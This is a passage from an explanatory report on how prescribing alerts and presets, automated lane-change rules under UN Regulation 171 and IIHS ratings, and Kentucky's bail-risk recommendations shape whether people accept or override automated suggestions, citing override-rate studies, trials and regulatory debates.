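The software in which doctors write prescriptions influences their orders through alerts and presets. An alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, when the software compares the new order with the patient's record. For example, if a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, an alert warns that the two drugs together can cause bleeding and advises against the order. A preset fills in part of the order before the doctor has decided, so the box for the number of tablets might already contain 20 when the order form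 opens.

A pop-up alert holds the order until the doctor responds. The doctor can usually dismiss it with a click or two, sometimes also picking a reason from a list, and the order then goes through as written. Other alerts need no response, so the order goes through even if the doctor never reads them.

The doctor has to sign the prescription, so the prescription as a whole follows a consent design. Each preset the software fills in follows a veto design, because it goes through unless the doctor changes it. There is no countdown, and the response window closes when the doctor signs.

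### How often doctors override alerts

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found only nine studies that reported override rates. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, drew on 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Doctors overrode 79.8 per cent of these alerts on average, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 per cent. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the average at 90 per cent.

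The variation among studies matters more than the gap between the two averages. In the 2024 review, practically all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average may not describe any particular hospital.

Differences within a single hospital can be just as large. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports figures from a specialist hospital whose software had three levels of alert.

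| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Together, the alerts stopped about 33 per cent of the prescriptions, an overall override rate of about 67 per cent. If the hospital deleted every reminder, the override rate would drop to about 44 per cent even if doctors responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. A falling override rate is therefore weak evidence that doctors are paying more attention to alerts.

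The table also cannot show that turning a reminder into a mandatory alert would stop 97 per cent of prescriptions, because the levels covered different problems. For example, wrong doses mostly triggered warnings, while doubtful reasons for prescribing a drug triggered reminders because the hospital had downgraded those alerts.

### Whether the overrides were mistakes

A doctor who overrides a bad alert has done the right thing. To measure how often this happens, researchers have reviewers read patients' records and judge whether each override was appropriate.

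The study behind the 340,000 overrides did this. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reports that clinicians at the 793-bed hospital overrode 73.3 per cent of alerts and that about 60 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. Out of every 1,000 alerts, clinicians accepted 267, rightly overrode about 440 and wrongly overrode about 293. Even if all 267 accepted alerts were good, only about 560 of the 1,000 should have been followed, and clinicians followed fewer than half of those.

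The averages combine very different kinds of alert. Nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, compared with 26.4 per cent for alerts about drugs unsuitable at the patient's age and only 2.2 per cent for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that wanted fewer alerts could start by cutting the first two kinds, but cutting the kidney alerts would remove warnings that doctors should have followed. AHRQ PSNet cautions that the hospital studied used a rather old system it had built itself, so the figures may not apply to the commercial software that most hospitals buy.

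Becker's Hospital Review reports that, in a study of six intensive care units, two independent reviewers judged 81.6 per cent of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Patients suffered more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones, which is some evidence that the reviewers' judgements were valid. Across the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 to over 90 per cent. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a US government review, concludes that the type of alert largely determines whether an override is appropriate.

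*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes a hospital system in which most alerts had appropriate content, but many did not matter for the patient concerned. For instance, an alert that two drugs can raise a patient's potassium adds little if the doctor already measures it every morning.

The reasons doctors enter when they override an alert do not help much in telling these cases apart. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that "Will monitor" was among the most common. Some doctors who choose it presumably do monitor the patient, but others may choose it just to dismiss the alert quickly.

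### Whether alerts protect patients

A system with many useless alerts might still be worth having if the rest prevented serious harm. The evidence that drug-interaction alerts do this is disappointing. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) found only eight suitable studies, seven of them randomised trials, with a total of 43,413 patients. The alerts did influence what doctors prescribed, but the odds of the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent were only 14 per cent lower with alerts than without. The uncertainty ranged from a 44 per cent reduction to a 34 per cent increase. A worthwhile benefit is still possible, but it is odd that nobody has clearly demonstrated one after decades of use.

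A newer study suggests why alerts that change prescribing may not benefit patients. Young, Baysari and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic medical record-integrated opioid-related drug-drug interaction alerts and associated harm*, examined 1,144 patients who received opioid painkillers in five Australian hospitals, some of which had introduced electronic records with pop-up alerts about opioid interactions. The alerts cut the odds that a patient would have any potential interaction by 45 per cent, but did not measurably reduce the interactions that pharmacists considered clinically relevant. Doctors may mostly have stopped prescribing combinations that posed little danger, perhaps because those were the easiest to give up.

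Only 11 of the 1,144 patients came to harm from an interaction, so a study of this size could hardly have detected a change in harm. The small number also limits how much good the alerts could do. AHRQ PSNet's *Drug-drug interactions and actual harm to hospitalized patients* summarises a 2024 study in which about a quarter of potential interactions were clinically relevant and harm was also rare, and mostly mild. Patients in that study became less likely to receive interacting drugs together after the hospitals adopted electronic prescribing, even without alerts.

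Prescribing software looks more effective when researchers evaluate all its functions. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* found moderately strong evidence that electronic ordering combined with decision support reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries. The poor results above concern alerts about drug interactions and should not count as evidence against other functions, such as calculating a child's dose.

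### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how a doctor who keeps dismissing false alerts starts dismissing alerts out of habit, including the occasional one that could have prevented harm.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as alerts per patient visit increased. It also describes a large academic hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75 per cent fewer alerts, and doctors accepted more of those that remained.

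Neither result is conclusive. Patients who set off many alerts often have complicated illnesses and take many drugs, and their doctors may already know the risks. In the hospital that redesigned its system, the acceptance rate would have risen even if doctors had behaved the same, because the redesign presumably removed the alerts they used to dismiss.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows how hard it is to separate fatigue from other causes. The alerts concerned common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, for patients who are genetically slow to break them down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37 per cent. Overridden alerts averaged slightly more alert instances than accepted ones (2.23 compared with 2.01), as one would expect if repetition wears doctors down.

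But the patient's history made a much larger difference. Doctors overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had already used a painkiller of this kind. The study's totals imply that they overrode only about 4 per cent of the others. Repeated alerts are probably for patients who keep taking the same drug, and a doctor whose patient has taken ibuprofen for years without trouble has a reason to override that is unrelated to being tired of alerts.

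Two other results from the same study count against fatigue as the main cause. The override rate was 40 per cent in both 2020 and 2024 and slightly lower in between, so doctors did not become steadily more dismissive. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for the patients who break the drugs down most slowly (30 per cent) than for those with a milder form of the problem (39 per cent), a distinction they would not have made if they were dismissing alerts by reflex.

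Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to measure it. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy, which assumes without proof that more alerts mean more fatigue. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

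Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a known starting point. Suppose doctors at one hospital respond appropriately to 80 per cent of alerts in the first month and 50 per cent a year later. Doctors at a second hospital respond appropriately to 50 per cent from the first day. By this measure only the first hospital shows fatigue, although both end at the same rate. The second may have had badly designed alerts from the start, or doctors who never trusted them.

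If doctors dismiss every kind of alert at a similar rate, fatigue is a likely cause, and fewer, more specific alerts should help. If they wrongly dismiss one kind in particular, they may be misjudging the danger, and explaining it more clearly might work better. In that case, making the alerts more selective could remove some that patients needed.

The interviews in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* suggest that timing and usefulness also matter. One participant, who opened patients' charts for a specific purpose, dismissed a prompt to update a patient's resuscitation status because it was not the priority at that moment. The same participant wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood results were back. Another reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them. An override rate alone could not show whether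 doctors ignored alerts because they were fatigued or because they did not rely on them.

The practical advice is nevertheless fairly consistent. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends that hospitals limit interaction alerts to severe risks and keep tracking override rates and users' comments. This seems sensible whether or not fatigue is the right diagnosis, because an irrelevant alert wastes a doctor's time even if it does no lasting damage to their attention.

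### The hard stop that worked too well

A hospital can also make an alert harder to dismiss. In August 2006 Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began a randomised trial of this. They chose warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic also sold as Bactrim, because taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter, so irrelevant alerts should have been less of a problem than usual.

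Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical school and health system, distinguishes three strengths of alert. A soft stop warns the clinician but lets the order through, while a hard stop blocks it. The trial tested the third, a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to this alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

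| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

At the usual rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the nearly hard stop led them to drop about 85 more. Very few alerts have changed prescribing this much.

Four patients in the hard-stop group waited up to three days for a drug they needed, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. For two of them the drug was the antibiotic, and for the other two it was warfarin. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because its members thought the new alert so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave any patients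 with the usual practice.

Giving up an order that the patient urgently needed could count as a desired response in the trial, because the clinician did not reorder within ten minutes. The trial's measure of success therefore could not have revealed the delays, which the researchers found only because they were separately watching for unintended effects.

It is less clear that the alert did more harm than good. In the trial, there were about 21 extra dropped orders for every delay, and each of the other dropped orders may have spared a patient some risk of bleeding. If, for illustration, the combination caused serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients, the alert would have prevented between one and two serious bleeds while causing four delays. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how dangerous the delays were. A patient with a severe infection might die without the antibiotic,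 so the board had good reason to worry even though these four patients were unharmed.

The four cases also show why doctors need a practical way to override an alert, as well as the authority to do so. A doctor who is sure of an order can dismiss an ordinary alert in a few seconds, but the nearly hard stop blocked the order until the doctor completed a procedure that the designers had deliberately made unpleasant. If the doctor did not complete it, the patient went without the treatment.

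After the trial, the two hospitals relied on pharmacists to telephone anyone who ordered both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, which Strom said could be justified, for instance in some people with HIV. A call interrupts the doctor at least as much as an alert does, but a pharmacist, unlike a blocked screen, can listen to the reason for the order and suggest another antibiotic.

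### Presets that change what doctors order

A preset affects the prescription without interrupting the doctor. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* followed a health system that made a 90-day supply the preset for statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that patients often take for years. Before the change, in 2022, doctors wrote 70.7 per cent of 5,698 statin prescriptions for 90 days. Afterwards, they did so for 91.7 per cent of 18,530. Prescriptions for a thyroid drug served as a comparison, in case doctors were moving towards longer prescriptions anyway. After allowing for this, the increase was 20.3 percentage points.

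About 29 per cent of prescriptions had previously been for some other length, so the preset seems to have changed roughly seven in ten of those. By the same calculation, Strom's nearly hard stop changed about half of the orders that clinicians would otherwise have repeated. The preset therefore changed a larger share of decisions than the stop, which was designed to be inconvenient. The stakes were very different, though. Few doctors have strong feelings about whether a statin prescription lasts 30 or 90 days, but a doctor who orders an antibiotic for a sick patient usually wants the patient to have it.

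The preset also made prescribing more equal. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and people in poorer areas were less likely to get 90 days' supply, apparently because of how doctors used their discretion. Afterwards, the gap between Hispanic and white patients shrank from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points, and the other gaps closed.

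A longer supply could be unsuitable if the doctor soon needed to change the drug or its strength, because the patient would have to throw away the leftover tablets. Doctors made such a change within 90 days in 2.8 per cent of cases before the new preset and 2.6 per cent after it, so there was no sign of this problem.

The clearest evidence that a preset can change what doctors order comes from a study that later removed the preset. The researchers wanted doctors to check patients' platelets, the blood cells that help with clotting, after a transfusion. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* reports that doctors ordered the test for 7 per cent of patients before it became the preset, 59.4 per cent afterwards, and 7.5 per cent once the preset was reversed. A training campaign or a new guideline could also have caused the rise, but neither would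 explain why orders fell when the preset was reversed.

That fall is also slightly worrying. Doctors had ordered the test for most patients for a while, but almost none kept it up. They seem to have accepted the preset without getting into the habit of ordering the test or becoming convinced that they should.

Presets have less effect where doctors already have firm views. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* describes a trial that randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments and covered 21,331 opioid prescriptions. A preset of ten tablets raised the share of prescriptions for ten or fewer by 7.6 percentage points, but the trial found no significant difference in patients' use of health services. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* found that a new preset improved prescribing at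 a site where doctors often departed from national recommendations, but not at one where they mostly followed them. Unlike an alert, the preset saved doctors keystrokes at both sites.

### When the preset is wrong

Presets are easy to accept, which is dangerous when they do not suit the patient. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, studied an emergency department whose software filled in a quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. They suspected that this preset led doctors to prescribe more tablets than they would otherwise have thought necessary. The department removed the preset, so prescribers had to enter a quantity themselves, and opioid prescribing was lower in the next four months than in the four months before.

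This suggests that some of the earlier prescriptions were larger than the doctors themselves would have chosen. The study cannot show which patients got too much, and because it had no comparison department, part of the fall might have had another cause. Still, the result fits the randomised trial, where a different preset also changed the number of tablets.

The department and its doctors would have had trouble noticing the problem while the preset was in place. An alert leaves a record each time a doctor overrides it, so reviewers can later check whether the doctor was right. With a preset, as with other veto designs, the record is the same whether the doctor approved the order or wasn't paying attention. To find the error, somebody has to change the preset or compare the orders with what each patient needed.

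Hospitals often group the drugs for a common condition or operation into an order set, so that a doctor can order them together. AMIA recommends suppressing interaction alerts between drugs in the same set, since the people who prepared it should already have considered the combination. The study of painkiller alerts mildly supports this recommendation, as doctors overrode 43 per cent of alerts on drugs from order sets and about 37 per cent of the rest. But if a set contains a mistake, suppressing the alert removes one of the few prompts that might lead a doctor to question it.

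### How far the general evidence on defaults can be trusted

Psychologists and economists have studied presets in many settings outside hospitals, from pension plans to restaurant menus. They class setting a default as a kind of nudge, which is a change in how options appear that leaves every option available. A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues concluded that nudging is effective and widely applicable. It drew on more than 200 studies with over 440 measured effects, according to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*.

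The main criticism concerns unpublished studies. Suppose 1,000 teams test a nudge that does nothing. Their results scatter around zero by chance, with a standard error of 0.2 on the scale researchers use to compare such studies. If journals publish only positive, statistically significant results, about 25 studies will appear, with an average effect of about 0.47. A reader who combined them would wrongly conclude that the nudge has a sizeable effect.

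Mertens and colleagues had detected moderate publication bias and still considered nudges effective. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several statistical models of the bias. After correcting for the bias, they found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also interpreted the data differently from Mertens and colleagues, and argued that researchers should find out under what conditions nudges help.

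The reanalysis is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much nudges change behaviour, but a weaker reason to doubt that a preset can change a prescription. Its main finding covers nudges as a whole, and a reminder or a rearranged menu works differently from an order that goes through by itself. In the platelet study, the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the preset, which is evidence that no statistical correction can provide.

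Hospital research can have the same bias. The review that includes the platelet study covered nine changes of preset, and all nine improved the outcome. Unsuccessful changes may be missing, because a hospital that changes a preset and sees no effect has little reason to write a paper about it. Three of the studies were also at serious risk of bias, and two gave too little information to judge.

The average benefit of hospital presets is therefore probably smaller than the published studies suggest. The 7.6-point effect in the randomised opioid trial may be a better guide to an ordinary case than the 52-point effect in the platelet study. A hospital can test its own preset by switching back to the old setting for a few weeks, as in the platelet study.

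## Lane changes that a car proposes or starts by itself

A driver whose car is about to change lanes has only a few seconds to check the decision, less time than a doctor has to check a preset before signing a prescription. Many new cars can steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver supervises. The car industry calls this Level 2, or partial automation, and the driver remains responsible for what the car does.

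Some of these cars can also change lanes. In a driver-initiated lane change, the car doesn't propose the move, so the driver has to notice that it would be useful and order it. A Mercedes-Benz with this feature, for example, moves over after the driver operates the indicator, if its sensors find the next lane clear.

A driver-confirmed lane change is a consent design, in which the car proposes the change and waits for the driver to accept. When Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot in 2018, the car suggested lane changes and the driver accepted them by moving the indicator stalk. Some BMWs instead accept a glance at the door mirror, which makes the driver look in the direction any danger would come from.

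A system-initiated lane change is a veto design, in which the car signals and moves over unless the driver stops it. Tesla added such lane changes in 2019 by letting drivers turn off the confirmation request. The car then changes lanes without any signal from the driver, who can stop it by taking over the steering.

### The rules in UN Regulation No. 171

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that apply in the European Union, Japan and several other countries, but not in the United States. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", its name for Level 2 systems, and came into force on 22 September 2024. The regulation defines a manoeuvre as any change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A later rule separates manoeuvres into three kinds by what has to happen before the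 car may start one.

| | Driver-initiated | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen first | The driver gives a command that the car did not ask for | The driver accepts the car's proposal | The driver gets enough notice to react |
| If the driver does nothing | The car stays in its lane | The car stays in its lane | The car changes lanes, if its own checks allow it |
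| Notice | None | A visual signal and "sufficient time" to confirm | At least 3 seconds "where possible" |
| Where the rules permit it | Motorways and, under extra conditions, other roads | Motorways and, under extra conditions, other roads | Motorways and their slip roads, under the first amendments |

An older regulation restricted lane-changing systems to motorways, according to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way*. A car may now also change lanes on roads with pedestrians and cyclists, but only if it can avoid putting them at risk of a collision.

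A proposal to change lanes can quickly become outdated. Regulators want a car approaching from behind to be able to slow down gently and still keep a gap of one second. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) gives the necessary distance as 1.4·*d* + *d*²/6 + *v*, where *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and *d* is how much faster the approaching car is going, both in metres per second. The formula allows the approaching driver 1.4 seconds to react and assumes braking at 3 metres per second squared.

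If the first car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other at 130 km/h, the distance is about 51 metres. The faster car closes in by 25 metres every three seconds, so a gap of 60 metres is large enough when the car proposes the lane change but too small if the driver takes three seconds to confirm. The car therefore has to check the lane again after the driver confirms, and must stay in its own lane if the other is no longer clear or the reason for moving has gone.

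The first version of the regulation left most of the rules for system-initiated manoeuvres blank, marked "Reserved". UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) filled them in. Under the proposal, the driver must have enough time to reject a manoeuvre and an easily accessible way to do so. If the driver rejects it, the car may not start the same manoeuvre again unless the circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

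Several time limits determine how long the driver has and how closely the car must monitor the driver. The limits on looking away and letting go of the wheel apply above 10 km/h.

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice before a system-initiated manoeuvre | At least 3 seconds, where possible |
| Indicator on before a front wheel crosses the line | At least 3 seconds, or less where national rules allow it |
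| Driver looks away before the car asks for eyes on the road | At most 5 seconds |
| Driver lets go of the wheel before the car asks for hands on it | At most 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Wait after a request for eyes on the road before a system-initiated manoeuvre | 7 seconds |

The two three-second periods can overlap, so the driver may first learn of the lane change when the indicator comes on. The car may also start moving towards the line during this time, because the three seconds in the indicator rule end when the wheel crosses the line.

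The driver can stop the manoeuvre by turning the steering wheel, which must take no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift a five-kilogram bag. The driver can override the system's control of the speed by braking harder than it does, and can switch the whole system off at any time.

The proposed amendments make an exception to the usual veto design. The car may start a manoeuvre itself only if it has detected that the driver recently looked in the appropriate direction; otherwise it stays in its lane. In the waterworks example, the countdown would close the valve only if a camera had detected the operator looking at the pressure gauge.

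Suppose a driver fails to respond to 100 proposals, 50 times while looking elsewhere and 50 times while daydreaming with eyes on the road and mirrors. A plain veto design would carry out all 100, and a consent design would carry out none. The gaze check would block the 50 made while the driver was looking elsewhere, but not the rest. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly detect whether a driver is thinking about the road.

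### How the permission has widened

Under the proposed 01 series, a car may start a manoeuvre by itself only on a motorway and only while it enforces the hands-on-wheel rule, which the amendments otherwise let some systems stop enforcing. Drivers must also confirm, while the car is stationary, that they have read the instructions. The car must request this confirmation at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell its users apart, but it need not ask again once it recognises a driver who has already confirmed.

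In January 2026 UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft 02 series and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed better monitoring of drivers but thought that its extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver-assistance systems too close to automated driving, in which the driver no longer has to supervise.

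In May the working party also approved a supplement to the 01 series for a vote in November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement [2] to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a draft that would let cars operate without prompting drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on "highway-like" roads, at up to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend GRVA/2026/18* (2026) defines these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a barrier or other physical separation between directions, and no crossings or intersections at the same level.

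### The American safety ratings

The United States has no comparable limits on these lane changes, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, rates partial automation as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS gives a good rating only if the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change, according to its *partial automation safeguards*. A car that changes lanes without confirmation could therefore meet the UN rules but not qualify for a good rating from IIHS.

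*Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (IIHS, 2020) recommended against enabling automatic lane changes, which cars such as the Mercedes-Benz GLE could already perform. But when IIHS announced its rating criteria in 2022, it accepted the feature on condition that the driver takes part. Its president, David Harkey, wanted safeguards that help drivers stay focused.

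The ratings are based on the view that partial automation has no proven safety benefit and makes it easier for attention to wander. Confirming a lane change at least gives the driver something to do. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it does not show that a driver who confirms also checks the mirror. Someone who has accepted hundreds of good proposals might move the stalk out of habit.

Drivers seem to prefer having more control. In a survey described in IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*, they overwhelmingly preferred lane changes that the driver triggers to ones that the vehicle starts. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey also preferred automation that acts only with their consent. Both surveys measured preferences and don't show which design is safer.

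The lane-change criterion was probably not the main reason for the poor results in the Institute's first ratings, published in March 2024. It belongs to the driver involvement category, in which the systems did best, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024).

### What road tests have measured

Few studies directly compare confirmed and unconfirmed lane changes, and Mattas and colleagues say research on how drivers interact with assisted lane changes is still limited. Their experiment comes closest to such a comparison. In autumn 2024 they drove six cars with commercial Level 2 systems for a week in ordinary traffic on a four-mile stretch of motorway near Nashville. Each car had a safety driver and at least one passenger who took notes.

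The team analysed 692 lane changes, including manual ones. Five of the cars could change lanes there at the driver's request. One of the five, Car D, could also propose a lane change and wait for confirmation, while Car E could start one without asking.

Car D's lane changes took around five seconds, compared with seven or more for the other systems. This does not show that confirmation makes lane changes faster, because the cars came from different manufacturers and Car D's software also moved the car sideways more quickly. Neither the safety drivers nor the passengers complained that Car D's lane changes felt uncomfortable or unsafe.

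Comparing lane changes within Car E is fairer, because that car made both requested and system-initiated ones. The system-initiated ones more often took a long time. Mattas and colleagues suggest that the developer should allow time for the driver to realise what is happening, which would explain the difference. But a slower lane change is not necessarily safer, and the experiment did not measure whether drivers noticed mistakes more often with one design than the other.

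The team studied safety using 161 lane changes in which another test car was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Cars D and E were being used for other experiments during the safety tests, so there was too little data to assess their safety margins. The safety results therefore cover only manual and driver-requested lane changes by three other cars.

In one of these lane changes, Car A pulled into a gap so small that the driver behind had to brake at more than 3 metres per second squared, which is unusual on a motorway. The people in the cars said at the time that it was unsafe, and the team did not try to repeat it. The driver of Car A had ordered this lane change, so a driver who orders one may not have judged the gap well and may not intervene if the car misjudges it.

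Drivers changing lanes by hand also started some lane changes with less room than the UN formula requires. In a few other cases, drivers took back the steering halfway through an assisted lane change. The videos showed no danger, and the researchers thought the drivers may just have been impatient. A count of interventions, like a count of overridden medication alerts, would therefore be a poor measure of how often the system was wrong.

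Other driver studies measure distraction rather than lane changes. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) cites work by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers experienced with assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system active as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more likely to disengage from driving the longer they used such systems. These results suggest that drivers may miss a three-second notice, but cannot show how many more mistakes would get through without confirmation.

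### The dispute over dropping confirmation

In March 2024 AVERE, a European industry association for electric vehicles, proposed rules to permit system-initiated manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal to include provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres*, 2024). UNECE says the main benefits of driver assistance in general are greater comfort and a lower workload. Drivers gain more of both benefits when they no longer have to confirm every overtaking manoeuvre.

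A carmaker could add that the gap can close while the car waits for the driver's answer, as in the example of the faster car behind. Frequent requests might also cause approval fatigue, so that drivers confirm without looking. Both arguments are reasonable, but they depend on drivers watching the road at least as well when the car changes lanes without requesting confirmation.

Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, doubts that they will. He wants regulators to prohibit Level 2 cars from starting manoeuvres by themselves for comfort until scientists agree that this is safe. He does not object to a car pulling over by itself because the driver has become unresponsive.

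Mütze argues that reliability makes supervision harder, because drivers stay alert when they often have to correct the car but may stop checking when it rarely needs correcting. A camera can get drivers to look at the road again without getting them to pay attention. He also considers it unfair to hold drivers responsible for a manoeuvre they neither started nor approved, when Level 3 systems can already take over both the driving and the responsibility on some motorways.

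His evidence about overreliance is strong, but much of it applies to partial automation in general. He cites two fatal Tesla crashes that investigators blamed on overreliance. In one, the car steered out of its lane, and in the other, a truck crossed its path. Requiring drivers to confirm lane changes would not have prevented either crash. The argument about responsibility is more specific to system-initiated manoeuvres, since it would still apply if the driver had been paying attention.

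The earlier model of consent and veto helps to show what evidence would settle the dispute. Suppose that missing a good lane change delays the driver by half a minute behind a lorry, and that one in 100 wrong lane changes causes a crash. If one in 10,000 unanswered proposals is wrong, requiring consent does less harm as long as a crash is worse than losing about 8,300 hours, or nearly a year. If only one in a million is wrong, the threshold rises to about 95 years, and a veto design is much easier to defend. An autopilot that follows collision advisories can be far less accurate and still be justified in acting by default, because doing nothing can destroy the aircraft.

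Such a calculation needs error rates from ordinary driving. At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated safety before amending it again. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the group drafting the amendments answered that each new series added uses for the technology and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety, and invited all delegations to send data.

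## Judges, lenders and stock workers who may depart from a recommendation

Unlike a driver who rejects a lane change, a judge who rejects the recommendation of a risk-scoring formula may have to give a reason, and may face public anger if the defendant then commits a crime. An employer can limit how many recommendations a worker may reject. But in the European Union, the law may treat a credit score as the decision if lenders hardly ever depart from it.

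### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post before release. Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how judges set bail in 2011. A court employee interviewed the defendant and added up points from a checklist of factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 points meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 to 24 meant high risk. Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, the employee telephoned a judge, who listened to the details and set bail within a few minutes. The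 employee could tell the judge the risk level but did not give the points.

In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges who wanted money bail for a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to give a reason, but a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law also required the call to include the defendant's risk level.

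This design was advisory because the judge still had to decide every case, and the law only made one answer slightly easier to give than the other.

Following the recommendation would also have required a large change in practice. About 90 per cent of cases were at low or moderate risk, but judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent. Albright calculates that the recommendation would have matched existing practice if it had covered only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. The formula ranked the defendants, and the legislature chose the score below which judges should release them. A judge who overrode the recommendation might therefore have trusted the score completely but wanted to take less risk than the legislature did.

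### How often judges departed from it

Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013, while the formula stayed the same. The new law also required police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences. Albright compared the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, where judges received no recommendation before or after the law. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everybody would affect both groups and cancel out.

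The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last column is what they imply about overrides, if nothing else changed.

| Cases | Released without money bail before the law | Estimated increase | Implied override rate after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | About 54% |
| Score of 0 | 60% | 14.8 points | About 25% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 points | About 72% |
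| Minor charge and no risk factors | 66% | 14.6 points | About 20% |

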